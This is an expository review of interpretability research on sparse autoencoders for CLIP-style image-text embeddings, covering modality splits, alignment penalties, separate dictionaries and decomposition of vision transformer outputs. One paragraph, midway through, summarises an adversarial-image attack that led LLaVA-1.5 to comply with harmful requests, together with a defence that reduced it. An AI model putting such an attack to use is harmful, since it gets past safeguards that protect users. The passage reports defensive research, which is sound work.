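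Kaushik and colleagues prove that a better-aligned dictionary exists under two conditions. All *n* matching pairs must have similarities above some positive constant, and a split dictionary of *p* directions must reproduce every embedding exactly with at most *k* non-negative activations. A dictionary of *p* + *n* directions can then reproduce the same embeddings with at most *k* + 1 activations each, and every photograph's activations have a positive similarity with its caption's. They infer that the embeddings don't make the split necessary and that SAEs tend to learn it because they are trained only on reconstruction.

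The theorem gives this inference limited support because the new dictionary may need an extra direction for every image–caption pair. A typical training set has roughly 3 million pairs, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' SAEs have 8,192 directions. A dictionary with a direction for every pair could treat each pair as a separate concept, so the theorem doesn't establish that a compact set of shared concepts exists.

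Their experiments also show that the split is incomplete. They classified images by comparing each image's SAE activations, instead of its embedding, with those of the category names. A fully split dictionary would give every category a similarity of zero and do no better than guessing, which is 10 per cent on CIFAR-10's ten categories. A standard TopK SAE reached 65.7 per cent, and an SAE trained to activate the same concepts for both members of a pair reached 84.2 per cent, compared with 91.6 per cent for CLIP itself. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the standard SAE reached 30.3 per cent and CLIP 68.6 per cent. The few concepts that fire for both modalities are evidently enough for many coarse distinctions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, take the opposing view that the split reflects real differences between image and text directions.

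### Choosing concepts one at a time

A more direct way to test the SAE's role is to keep the embeddings and change the encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Flat to Hierarchical* with an SAE based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. A standard SAE scores all the concepts at once, whereas this one selects them one at a time. It keeps track of a residual **r**, the part of the embedding that it has yet to explain, which at first is the whole embedding apart from a bias. Each step selects the concept with the highest dot product with the residual, and subtracts that concept's contribution:

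$$j=\arg\max_i\ \mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{r},\qquad a_j\leftarrow a_j+\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{r},\qquad \mathbf{r}\leftarrow\mathbf{r}-(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

When the directions have unit length, the new residual is orthogonal to the concept just selected, so similar concepts lose most of their advantage in the next step.

In a two-dimensional example, a photograph of a dog lies at (0.90, 0.44), where the first coordinate separates images from text and the second represents dogs. The dictionary contains two directions typical of images, "photo" and "snapshot", and a "dog" direction.

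| Concept | Direction | Score at first | Score after subtracting "photo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "photo" | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0 |
| "snapshot" | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.74 | −0.12 |
| "dog" | (0, 1) | 0.44 | 0.44 |

If each concept's score is its dot product with the embedding, TopK with *k* = 2 selects "photo" and "snapshot" and leaves out "dog". Matching pursuit selects "photo" and then "dog". For a caption at (−0.90, 0.44), it would select a "text" direction at (−1, 0) and then "dog", again with an activation of 0.44. The "dog" concept would therefore have a modality score of 0.5 under matching pursuit.

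Costa and colleagues trained standard and matching-pursuit SAEs on COCO embeddings from the same four models that Papadimitriou and colleagues studied, with five active concepts per input. The standard SAEs again produced modality scores near 0 and 1, while the matching-pursuit scores were spread much more evenly, with many concepts near 0.5. The researchers corrected for COCO's five captions per image, and other ways of balancing the modalities gave the same overall pattern. Since the embeddings were the same, the difference must come from the SAE. A modality score therefore depends on both the model and the SAE, and a dictionary full of unimodal concepts isn't enough to show that the model itself separates concepts by modality.

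Matching pursuit may not find the model's true concepts. Costa and colleagues hypothesize that the early steps explain what is specific to one modality and the later steps explain what the two share. The early steps also tend to have the largest activations, so unimodal concepts could still account for much of the energy even if the modality scores are evenly spread. The researchers say they don't intend the method as a superior SAE. Matching pursuit assumes that each concept can be explained after removing the previous ones, which suits hierarchies better than overlapping categories. A poor early choice can also affect every later step.

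Matching pursuit also isn't enough to recover shared concepts. Dhimoïla and colleagues built on the same kind of SAE and tested it on synthetic data in which shared concepts had the same direction in both modalities. Adding their training penalty raised the SAE's accuracy at identifying when each concept was active from 0.29 to 0.52.

### Scoring a model's own coordinates

Another way to avoid the SAE's influence is to do without one. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, score the coordinates of CLIP's embeddings directly. For coordinate *d* and *M* image–text pairs, their modality dominance score is

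$$R_d=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|x_{i,d}|}{|x_{i,d}|+|y_{i,d}|}$$

where $x_{i,d}$ is the coordinate's value for image *i* and $y_{i,d}$ its value for the matching text. They call a coordinate image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean of all the coordinates, text-dominant if it is more than one standard deviation below, and cross-modal otherwise.

Because the cut-offs are relative, these labels don't measure how strongly a coordinate favours one modality. If the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a coordinate with a score of 0.54 counts as text-dominant even though its values are larger for images. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 68 per cent of coordinates count as cross-modal, however widely the scores vary. Taking absolute values also removes differences in sign. A coordinate that equals 0.4 for every image and −0.4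 for every text has a score of 0.5, although it separates the modalities perfectly.

Yan and colleagues tested the labels by setting each group of coordinates to zero and using the rest to classify COCO images or texts. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen coordinates.

| Coordinates deleted | Image accuracy | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| 426 image-dominant | 75.0% | 70.2% |
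| 426 random | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| 554 text-dominant | 76.0% | 68.3% |
| 554 random | 75.6% | 69.3% |
| 44 cross-modal | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| 44 random | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The effects are in the expected direction but small. Deleting the image-dominant coordinates reduces image accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than deleting random ones, and the corresponding difference for text is 1.0 point. Yan and colleagues report relative standard deviations below 3 per cent over five runs, so at 75 per cent accuracy the standard deviation could be up to about 2 points. Deleting more than half of the coordinates at random lowers accuracy by only about 2 points on either task, so the information needed for these tasks is spread widely across the embedding.

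The group sizes are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the table, only 44 of the 1,024 coordinates are cross-modal, but the text describes cross-modal features as the majority. For another CLIP model and three related models, the paper gives cross-modal shares from 34 to 82 per cent.

The stated cut-offs can't produce the numbers in the table if the mean and standard deviation come from the same 1,024 coordinates. Measured in standard deviations, the coordinates' deviations from the mean must add up to zero, and their squares must add up to 1,024. The 554 text-dominant coordinates are each more than 1 standard deviation below the mean. Even if all 44 cross-modal coordinates were 1 above it, the 426 image-dominant ones would have to make up the remaining 510, an average of 1.20 each. The squares would then total at least 554 + 510²/426, or about 1,165, which exceeds 1,024.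 The deletion test must therefore have used different cut-offs or groups from those in the paper's definition, which makes its results harder to interpret.

Yan and colleagues also examined the 20 images and 20 texts with the highest values on each coordinate. One image-dominant coordinate responded to repeated patterns, one text-dominant coordinate to affectionate couples, and one cross-modal coordinate to outdoor scenery. To check these impressions, they used separate embedding models to measure how similar the top inputs were to one another. If the labels are informative, the top images should be more alike for image-dominant coordinates than for text-dominant ones, and the reverse should hold for texts. Both differences were slightly negative in CLIP itself, but became positive when they trained an SAE on CLIP and labelled its concepts instead. The labels therefore seem to describe SAE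 concepts better than raw coordinates. This is unsurprising because the contrastive loss doesn't favour any particular set of axes.

The labels made a larger difference in an experiment on adversarial images, pictures altered to make a model comply with a harmful request. The researchers changed a harmless landscape so that its CLIP embedding moved towards that of a picture containing the written request. They then gave the altered landscape and the request to LLaVA-1.5, a generative vision-language model, and the attacks succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time. As a defence, the researchers altered each picture again to bring a selected group of coordinates closer to those of a harmless image. The success rate fell to 62.7 per cent with image-dominant coordinates, 54.3 per cent with random ones, 35.4 per cent with cross-modal ones and 24.9 per cent with text-dominant ones. CLIP received only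 pictures in this experiment, so the text-dominant coordinates appear to carry the meaning of writing inside images as well as that of captions.

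## Whether an image concept and its text counterpart share a direction

An SAE's design affects which of its concepts fire for both modalities, so modality scores can't settle whether a model uses the same direction for "dog" in photographs and captions. Two research groups studied this more directly in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that CLIP and similar models have shared concept directions, and that an SAE finds them if its training favours them. Lee and colleagues argue that a concept's image and text directions differ, and that merging them distorts both. The bridges described by Papadimitriou and colleagues fall between these positions, with two similar directions per concept that fire on matching inputs.

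### Equal energy as a sign of a shared concept

Dhimoïla and colleagues assume that a few hidden concepts, such as "rabbit", "forest" and "running", generate both an image and its caption. Many dictionaries fit the resulting embeddings equally well. To choose among them, the researchers introduce the Iso-Energy assumption, which holds that a shared concept has the same average energy in both modalities:

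$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}\big[a_k^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\big[a_k^2\big]$$

Energy here means the average squared activation, not the average activation that Papadimitriou and colleagues use. A concept that fires at 0.5 on 4 per cent of photographs has an energy of 0.01. It satisfies the assumption if it fires either at 0.5 on 4 per cent of captions or at 1 on 1 per cent of them.

To apply the assumption, Dhimoïla and colleagues add a term to the loss of a matching-pursuit SAE, the kind that selects concepts one at a time. For a batch of *b* image–caption pairs, the loss of this aligned SAE is

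$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathbf{a}_i^{\text{image}}\cdot\mathbf{a}_i^{\text{text}}$$

where each vector of activations has length 1. The new term is the average cosine similarity between the activations of an image and those of its caption. It asks for more than the assumption does. A concept can have equal energy in both modalities without ever firing for an image and its own caption together, whereas the added term favours agreement pair by pair.

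The researchers set the weight β to about 0.0001, the largest value that lowers the share of explained variance by less than 0.05. Above 0.001, the SAE learned concepts that fire on every input, which raises the cosine similarity without describing anything.

The method was tested on two sets of synthetic embeddings with known concepts and cosine similarities like CLIP's. Each shared concept had almost exactly the same direction in both modalities in one set, and clearly different directions in the other. The table shows how far the learned directions were from the true ones (lower is better) and how closely the learned activations matched the true ones (1 is perfect).

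| True directions | SAE | Distance from true directions | Match with true activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Plain | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Same | Aligned | 0.184 | 0.52 |
| Different | Plain | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Different | Aligned | 0.185 | 0.81 |

The plain SAE mostly missed shared directions when they existed and learned spurious unimodal concepts instead. The aligned SAE recovered the shared concepts only partly. Its added term did not create false shared concepts when the directions differed, at least at the weight tested.

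### Bimodal concepts in six models

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained plain and aligned matching-pursuit SAEs, with 20 active concepts per input, on a million LAION pairs embedded by each of six models. The models include two sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. For each SAE, they calculated an alignment ratio by dividing the total bridge score of concept pairs that include a bimodal concept by the total for pairs of unimodal concepts. They also removed all unimodal concepts and measured how much less often the true partner ranked first among 256 candidates.

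| Model | Alignment ratio, plain SAE | Alignment ratio, aligned SAE | Retrieval loss, plain SAE (points) | Retrieval loss, aligned SAE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 0.33 | 4.23 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| CLIP, large | 1.57 | 4.09 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 4.07 | 16.02 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

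The ratio rose in every model, and removing unimodal concepts did less damage in the aligned SAEs. These results support the view that bimodal concepts carry most of the alignment. However, the paper overstates the increase when it describes the ratio as rising by more than an order of magnitude across models. The ratio rose about 13-fold in the smaller CLIP, but only 1.6- to 3.9-fold in the other five models.

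The paper also describes bimodal concepts as carrying the entire alignment signal, but in SigLIP 2, pairs with a bimodal concept account for only about 60 per cent of the total bridge score (a ratio of 1.48). That share may understate their role, because unimodal concepts that fire for every input inflate the total, or overstate it, because a pair counts as bimodal even when only one of its two concepts is. "Bimodal" is also defined broadly, as any modality score between 0.05 and 0.95, so it includes a concept with 90 per cent of its energy in images. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that moving the cut-offs changes little, because most scores lie near 0, 0.5 or 1.

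Removing unimodal concepts reduced retrieval more for the aligned SAE than for a plain TopK SAE. On the smaller CLIP, the aligned SAE lost 12 points and the TopK SAE lost 5. With a larger dictionary and 50 active concepts, the losses were 5.2 and 2.4 points. The TopK SAEs reconstructed the embeddings less accurately, but the results still show that the added term mainly corrects a weakness of matching pursuit on this test, not that it separates shared from private information better than ordinary SAEs do.

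### Removing the unimodal concepts

There is a geometric reason to expect retrieval to survive the removal. Write an image embedding as a shared part plus an image-only part, and a text embedding as a shared part plus a text-only part:

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}=(\mathbf{x}_{\text{s}}+\mathbf{x}_{\text{I}})\cdot(\mathbf{y}_{\text{s}}+\mathbf{y}_{\text{T}})$$

If the image-only part is orthogonal to both parts of the text vector, and the text-only part is orthogonal to the image's shared part, the image–text dot product equals $\mathbf{x}_{\text{s}}\cdot\mathbf{y}_{\text{s}}$. Removing the image-only and text-only parts then does not change any of these dot products, but rescaling the remaining vectors to length 1 can still change some rankings.

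The unimodal concepts with the most energy were variations on a single direction for each modality. Their average cosine similarity with one another was above 0.9, they never fired together, and roughly one fired for each input. They behave like a label that marks an input as an image or a text. Weaker unimodal concepts were more specific, such as badly cropped pictures on the image side and lists of names on the text side.

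Rebuilding the smaller CLIP's embeddings from bimodal concepts alone reduced the distance between the image and text means from 0.72 to 0.04. Subtracting each modality's mean also closes this distance, but it leaves the image and text distributions with different shapes. Dhimoïla and colleagues showed this with a classifier that used each embedding's distance to its tenth-nearest image. It distinguished captions from images with 99 per cent accuracy after mean subtraction and 63 per cent after removing unimodal concepts, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

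Mean subtraction was better for retrieval, though. Averaged over the six models, it raised the share of true partners ranked first by 1.0 point on LAION and 0.4 points on COCO, while removing unimodal concepts lowered it by 2.6 and 5.2 points. Merging the two distributions this way therefore made retrieval worse, so some of the concepts that the aligned SAE classes as unimodal must help match images with captions.

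All these comparisons start from embeddings reconstructed by the SAE, and reconstruction lowers accuracy more than removing the unimodal concepts does. The smaller CLIP classified 60 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly with its original embeddings, 35 per cent with the reconstructed ones and 34 per cent once the unimodal concepts were also removed. We can therefore conclude little from these results about the part of each embedding that the SAE fails to capture.

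### Adding a caption to an image

If some directions are shared, one should be able to edit an image embedding with words. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on FashionIQ, a collection of clothing photographs in which a short text describes how a target picture differs from a source picture. For a red shoe and the text "is not red but blue", the sum of the two embeddings should lie near a photograph of a blue shoe. The researchers compared the ordinary sum with one that adds only the text's bimodal concepts:

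$$\mathbf{q}=\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{source}}+\sum_{k\ \text{bimodal}}a_k^{\text{text}}\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{source}}$ is the rebuilt embedding of the source picture. The ordinary sum contains the text's modality label, which moves it away from all photographs. A classifier distinguished ordinary sums from real image embeddings with 86 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the model. For the restricted sums, accuracy fell to between 61 and 77 per cent. (For the smaller CLIP, the paper reports 77 per cent in one place and 63 per cent in another.)

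The restricted sums therefore look much more like images, but they are barely better at finding the target. Retrieval, averaged over the top 10 and top 50 results, rose from 68.1 to 68.3 per cent for the smaller CLIP and from 79.4 to 81.2 per cent for SigLIP, which gained the most. Searching with the source picture alone gave 56.7 and 68.6 per cent, respectively. The experiment also lacks an obvious control. Subtracting the average text embedding from the description before adding it would remove the modality label without a dictionary.

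### Separate dictionaries for images and text

Lee and colleagues drop the assumption that a concept has one direction. In their model, an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths $z_i$, but each modality has its own directions:

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i z_i\,\boldsymbol{\phi}_i,\qquad \mathbf{y}=\sum_i z_i\,\boldsymbol{\psi}_i$$

They call the case $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i\neq\boldsymbol{\psi}_i$ cross-modal feature heterogeneity. To measure it, they trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, so that neither could influence the other's directions. They then looked for units in the two SAEs that fire on matching image–text pairs and calculated the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between their directions. In CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP (another reproduction of CLIP), units that fired together more consistently had more similar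 directions. But even among pairs of units whose activations correlated at 0.8 or higher, the distances did not cluster near zero.

Co-activation is an indirect sign that two units represent the same concept, so the researchers also used COCO's human labels. They took the 65 object categories with at least 50 labelled images and 50 captions that mention them. For each category, they chose the image unit and the text unit that best separated inputs with the object from those without it. The mean cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.489 or an angle of about 61 degrees. The paired directions differ substantially but are far more alike than two random directions in 512 dimensions.

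Part of this distance could come from the SAEs, since training the same SAE twice gives somewhat different directions. As a baseline, Lee and colleagues trained two SAEs per modality from different random starting points and compared units whose activations correlated at 0.6 or higher.

| Units compared | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Image and image | 0.168 |
| Text and text | 0.170 |
| Image and text | 0.560 |

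If training noise were the only difference between the image and text directions, the cross-modal distance should also be about 0.17. Dividing the cross-modal cosine, 0.44, by the typical cosine within a modality, 0.83, corrects for this noise if the errors of separate training runs are independent. The corrected cosine is 0.53, or a distance of 0.47, so training noise explains only a small part of the average difference.

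The distance varies a good deal around this average, however. Among pairs in which both units were in the most stable 5 per cent across training runs, it fell to about 0.27. Lee and colleagues stress that this is still above zero, but it means that the most reliably measured concepts have directions about twice as close as the average. The fair baseline for these pairs would be the within-modality distance of equally stable units, which is presumably below 0.17. One explanation they offer for the uneven alignment is that contrastive training puts more pressure on frequent concepts than on rare ones. Units may also differ in scope. If the image unit responds to dogs on lawns and the text unit to dogs in general, their directions will differ even if the model has one direction for "dog".

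### Whether the distance survives removing the means

The modality gap could account for another part of the distance. Suppose that "dog" has one shared direction, but each SAE adds a component along the gap, positive for images and negative for text. If this component makes up a share *c* of each direction's squared length, the cosine between the two directions is 1 − 2*c*. A share of 26 per cent is enough to lower the cosine to the observed 0.489, even if the two directions are otherwise identical.

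Each SAE has a bias that can absorb its modality's mean, so the learned directions don't need to include a component along that mean. They may include one anyway, because embeddings have a fixed length. When a concept becomes stronger, the rest of the embedding must shrink, including the part that all images or all texts share. A direction that describes this change for "dog" in images would add the concept and subtract some of the image average. Lee and colleagues don't report the distances after subtracting each modality's mean or after removing the gap vector from the learned directions. Either test would show how much of the 0.511 comes from individual concepts.

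Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues found a nearly constant gap between image and text embeddings across COCO categories, which suggests that the gap has a large component common to all categories. But a single concept makes up only a modest part of a category's average embedding, so the small part of the gap that varies could still include a considerable difference between the concept's image and text directions.

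Lee and colleagues also prove that if the average cosine between matching images and texts is below 1, some concept has two directions. The proof assumes that a caption contains every concept in the picture at the same strength. Without this assumption, the conclusion fails. For example, suppose images and texts share one direction for "dog" and one for "grass". A photograph of a dog on grass at (0.8, 0.6) and the caption "a dog" at (1, 0) still have a cosine of only 0.8.

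### The cost of merging two directions

If the two directions differ, an SAE that uses one unit for both has to compromise between them. Lee and colleagues analyse this compromise for one concept whose directions have a cosine of ρ, in an SAE that activates one unit per input. They weight the alignment term by λ and, unlike Dhimoïla and colleagues, don't rescale the activations to length 1. With the concept's energy set to 1, the SAE has two options.

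It can keep separate units for $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ and $\boldsymbol{\psi}$. Reconstruction is then perfect, but the image and its caption have no active unit in common, so the alignment term is zero and so is the total loss. Or it can use a single unit. The best direction for that unit is the average of the two, rescaled to length 1, and each input then has an activation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. The total loss is

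$$\underbrace{2\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{2}}_{\text{reconstruction}}-\underbrace{\lambda\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}}_{\text{alignment}}$$

Merging becomes the better option when this is negative, which happens above the critical weight

$$\lambda^{*}=\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

For the measured cosine of 0.489, the critical weight is 1.022/1.489, or about 0.69. The term has no effect on the optimum until its weight exceeds this value, at which point the SAE replaces both directions with their average and loses (1 − 0.489)/2, or about 0.26, of the concept's energy in each modality. These values can't be compared directly with Dhimoïla and colleagues' much smaller weight, because their loss is on a different scale.

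Lee and colleagues found the same behaviour in synthetic data. An SAE shared by both modalities tended to merge image and text directions that were close but distinct, and it recovered them less accurately than two separate SAEs did. The shared SAE did better when the directions were identical.

The theorem's restriction to one active unit per input matters a great deal. With a second active unit, an SAE can share a concept without losing anything. Let **s** be the average direction and **r** the direction of the difference between the two, each with length 1. Then

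$$\boldsymbol{\phi}=0.863\,\mathbf{s}+0.505\,\mathbf{r},\qquad \boldsymbol{\psi}=0.863\,\mathbf{s}-0.505\,\mathbf{r}$$

The unit for **s** activates equally for both modalities, while **r** is an image-only concept and −**r** is a text-only concept. The image and text embeddings are unchanged, so their cosine is still 0.489. "Two linked directions" and "one shared direction plus a private remainder" can therefore describe the same embeddings. Kaushik and colleagues' theorem on split dictionaries relies on a similar construction, and Dhimoïla and colleagues use one in their synthetic data.

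Whether a shared or a split dictionary is simpler depends on whether the remainders are alike across concepts. A remainder is the part of an image or text direction left over after subtracting the concept's shared direction. Suppose 1,000 concepts each have an image direction and a text direction. A split dictionary lists all 2,000. If the two directions differ by the same vector for every concept, a shared dictionary needs only 1,002 directions, one for each concept and one label for each modality. If every concept has its own remainders, the shared dictionary needs 3,000, with one shared direction and two remainders for each concept.

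Lee and colleagues gave a shared SAE as many directions as two separate SAEs had in total, and the reconstruction errors on CLIP's embeddings were almost the same, 0.090 and 0.089. This hints that most directions are not common to both modalities, because otherwise the shared SAE could have used the spare half of its dictionary for further concepts and reduced its error. But in Dhimoïla and colleagues' synthetic test, the plain SAE failed to find shared directions that did exist, so Lee and colleagues' shared SAE may also have missed some.

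### Matching the concepts after training

Lee and colleagues conclude that one should learn the directions separately and match them later. Their method trains an SAE for each modality, calculates the correlation between every image unit and every text unit on matching image–text pairs, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. It then renumbers the text units to match their image partners, without changing any direction.

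They compared this method with three shared SAEs trained on 2.8 million image–text pairs from the web, embedded by the smaller CLIP model. One was plain, one had Dhimoïla and colleagues' alignment term, and one had a group-sparse term that Kaushik and colleagues proposed for the same purpose. They scored retrieval by comparing the activations of images and captions, not their embeddings.

| Method | Reconstruction error | COCO, right caption first | COCO, right image first | ImageNet accuracy |
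|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, Iso-Energy term | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, group-sparse term | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Matching more than doubled the retrieval scores of every shared SAE while keeping the lowest reconstruction error. But with 64 active units instead of 32, the group-sparse SAE ranked the right caption first slightly more often than the matched SAEs did, at 11.8 per cent compared with 11.2. With the larger OpenCLIP, the matched SAEs scored 27.4 per cent and the SAE with the Iso-Energy term scored 27.1, a difference well within the variation between runs. On ImageNet, the group-sparse SAE was ahead in every setting except 16 active units.

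The one-to-one pairing is imperfect. It joined the image unit and the text unit that best detected a category for 29 of the 65 COCO categories. This is still more than the plain shared SAE, which used one unit for both in 16 categories, or the versions with the Iso-Energy term (18) and the group-sparse term (5). Replacing the pairing with a rotation that can mix units also improved retrieval. In a single run, the right caption came first 25.5 per cent of the time with the rotation and 18.7 per cent with the pairing. This fits Papadimitriou and colleagues' observation that bridges often connect groups of concepts, not single ones. With the rotation, however, a reader can no longer see which text concept corresponds to which image concept.

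The matched units also provide a different way to edit an image with words. For "elephant", Lee and colleagues found the text unit that responds most selectively to captions about elephants and added the direction of its image partner to pictures without elephants. Across the 80 COCO categories, pictures of the desired object ranked higher in the results with this method than with the shared SAEs. The method translates text directions into image directions before adding them to the image, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues' arithmetic adds the text directions themselves.

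### Rebuilt embeddings and sparse codes

The low score for the Iso-Energy term and Dhimoïla and colleagues' results seem to conflict because the two groups measure different things. Dhimoïla and colleagues compare rebuilt embeddings, whereas Lee and colleagues compare the lists of activations, known as sparse codes. If a photograph activates only "pictured dog" and its caption only "written dog", matching gives the two units the same number, which raises the similarity of their codes from 0 to 1. Renumbering doesn't change the similarity of the rebuilt embeddings.

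A dictionary can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. The unmatched SAEs in the table are an extreme case. They reconstruct the embeddings best, but their codes are useless for retrieval because their features are numbered arbitrarily.

The two groups also applied the Iso-Energy term to different SAEs. Dhimoïla and colleagues added it to matching pursuit, which removes the modality label early and can then select a shared concept. Lee and colleagues added it to a TopK SAE, where the reconstruction error rose only from 0.090 to 0.091 and the retrieval scores stayed within the variation between runs. By their own theorem, merging directions 61 degrees apart should raise the error much more, so the term may have been too weak in this experiment to merge many concepts. The comparison is good evidence that later matching improves sparse codes, but weaker evidence on whether an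 effective alignment term would find shared directions.

### What each autoencoder forces images and text to share

An SAE can make images and text share units, directions or both, and the methods differ mainly in this choice.

| Method | Encoder | Concept directions | Agreement imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned SAE (Dhimoïla and colleagues) | Shared | Shared | Similar activations for each pair |
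| Group-sparse SAE (Kaushik and colleagues) | Shared, with separate offsets | Shared | Same active units for each pair |
| *SAVERA* | Shared | Separate | Similar activations |
| Separate SAEs (Lee and colleagues) | Separate | Separate | Numbering, after training |
| Structured SAE | Shared | Shared | Similar units within an image region |

Kaushik and colleagues' group-sparse term adds up, over all units, the combined activation of an image and its caption:

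$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}}=\sum_j\sqrt{\big(a_j^{\text{image}}\big)^2+\big(a_j^{\text{text}}\big)^2}$$

If an image and its caption activate different units at a strength of 1, the penalty term is 1 + 1 = 2. If they activate the same unit, it is only √2, or about 1.41, so training favours shared units. The SAE also subtracts a separate learned offset from each modality to remove the constant part of the modality gap. During training, it disables a random 20 per cent of units, the same ones for an image and its caption, so that the same remaining units are available to both.

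On SigLIP 2, this raised the number of units that fired at least once for each modality from 3,206 to 6,972 out of 12,288. On CLIP, it raised the accuracy of classifying ImageNet photographs from their activations by 7 points to 37.3 per cent, still far below the accuracy of using the embeddings. If the directions differ, the term has the same weakness as the Iso-Energy term. In Lee and colleagues' one-concept analysis, with a cosine of 0.489 and activations of 1, it merges the directions at weights above 0.66, and at weights above 1.22 the loss is lowest when the concept never fires.

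Concepts are easier to name when images and text share directions, because the usual method names each concept after the word with the nearest text embedding. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier to detect blonde hair in photographs of celebrities and looked for the concepts that contributed most to it. With the plain SAE, the names included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With the group-sparse SAE, they included "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which also showed that the classifier associated blonde hair with women. A direction that suits only images may be too far from any word's embedding for this naming method to work.

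Images and text can share an encoder without sharing directions. *SAVERA* (2026), a method for connecting separately trained vision and language models, uses one encoder for both but a separate decoder for each, and trains the activations of adapted visual features to agree with those of captions. It describes an earlier method, VL-SAE, as also seeking a unified concept representation for images and text. Separate decoders avoid the loss in Lee and colleagues' theorem. An encoder row that points along the average of the two "dog" directions gives both inputs the same score, and each decoder can then restore its own modality's direction exactly. The 26 per cent loss comes from sharing a direction rather than a unit.

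In a generative vision-language model, an SAE takes vectors for individual image patches and words as input, so there is no single pair of embeddings to align. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) train one dictionary on both kinds of vector in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They group neighbouring patches that attend strongly to one another into regions. Extra loss terms, which don't involve text, then encourage patches in the same region to activate the same units and different regions to activate different ones.

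The regions where units fired matched visible objects better as a result. At layer 15, the average overlap (shared area divided by combined area) rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The effect on text was smaller. Liao and colleagues had language models summarise what activates each unit in images and in text, then judge whether the two summaries agree. The share of units whose summaries agreed rose by 4.3 per cent at layer 5. This suggests that some disagreement between modalities comes from untidy visual concepts. The result can't show that the model uses one direction for both modalities, because each unit in a shared dictionary has only one direction.

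## Where the image encoder computes its concepts

Dictionary methods start from finished embeddings. To find which parts of the image encoder contribute a concept to an embedding, researchers split the embedding into the terms that add up to it, which is easiest when the encoder is a vision transformer.

### An embedding as a sum

A vision transformer turns each patch of the picture into a vector and appends another vector, the class token, which becomes the output. In every layer, an attention block adds information from other positions to each vector. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each vector separately and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

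Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this structure to write CLIP's image embedding, before its rescaling to length 1, as

$$\mathbf{x}=P\mathbf{z}^0+\sum_{l}P\,\text{Att}^l+\sum_{l}P\,\text{MLP}^l$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^0$ is the class token's starting value, $\text{Att}^l$ and $\text{MLP}^l$ are what layer *l* adds to it, and *P* is the linear map into the joint space. Each attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, so its contribution splits further into heads *h* and positions *i*:

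$$\text{Att}^l=\sum_h\sum_i\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}\,\mathbf{z}_i^{l-1}$$

The attention weight α sets how much the head takes from position *i*, and the matrix *W* determines what it takes.

After multiplication by *P*, every term is a vector in the joint space and can be compared with the embedding of a text. The similarity between a photograph and "a dog" then splits into a contribution from each head at each patch. Adding up the heads' contributions at each patch gives a map of where in the picture the similarity comes from. Gandelsman and colleagues used these maps to separate objects from backgrounds in ImageNet photographs and classified 75.2 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3 per cent for the best earlier method in their comparison.

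One step of the encoder isn't additive. Before applying *P*, the encoder divides the class token by the standard deviation of the token's coordinates. The researchers record this number for each image and treat it as a constant. This makes the sum exact for that image, although the constant depends on all the contributions together.

To find which contributions matter, they used mean ablation, which replaces a contribution with its average over many images so it no longer depends on the input image. Their main model was ViT-L, an OpenCLIP model with 24 layers of 16 heads. Replacing all its MLP contributions lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3 to 74.1 per cent. Replacing the attention contributions of every layer except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy fell drastically when they replaced those of the last four as well.

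These results show where concepts enter the output, which may not be where the network computes them. The vectors $\mathbf{z}_i^{l-1}$ that a late head reads already contain everything the earlier layers added. If an early MLP detects fur and a late head copies the result to the class token, the copied result appears in the head's term of the sum, not the MLP's.

### Labelling heads with TextSpan

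The last four layers of ViT-L contain 64 heads. Gandelsman and colleagues described each one with an algorithm called TextSpan, which searches for texts that account for the differences in a head's contribution from one image to the next. It works as follows:

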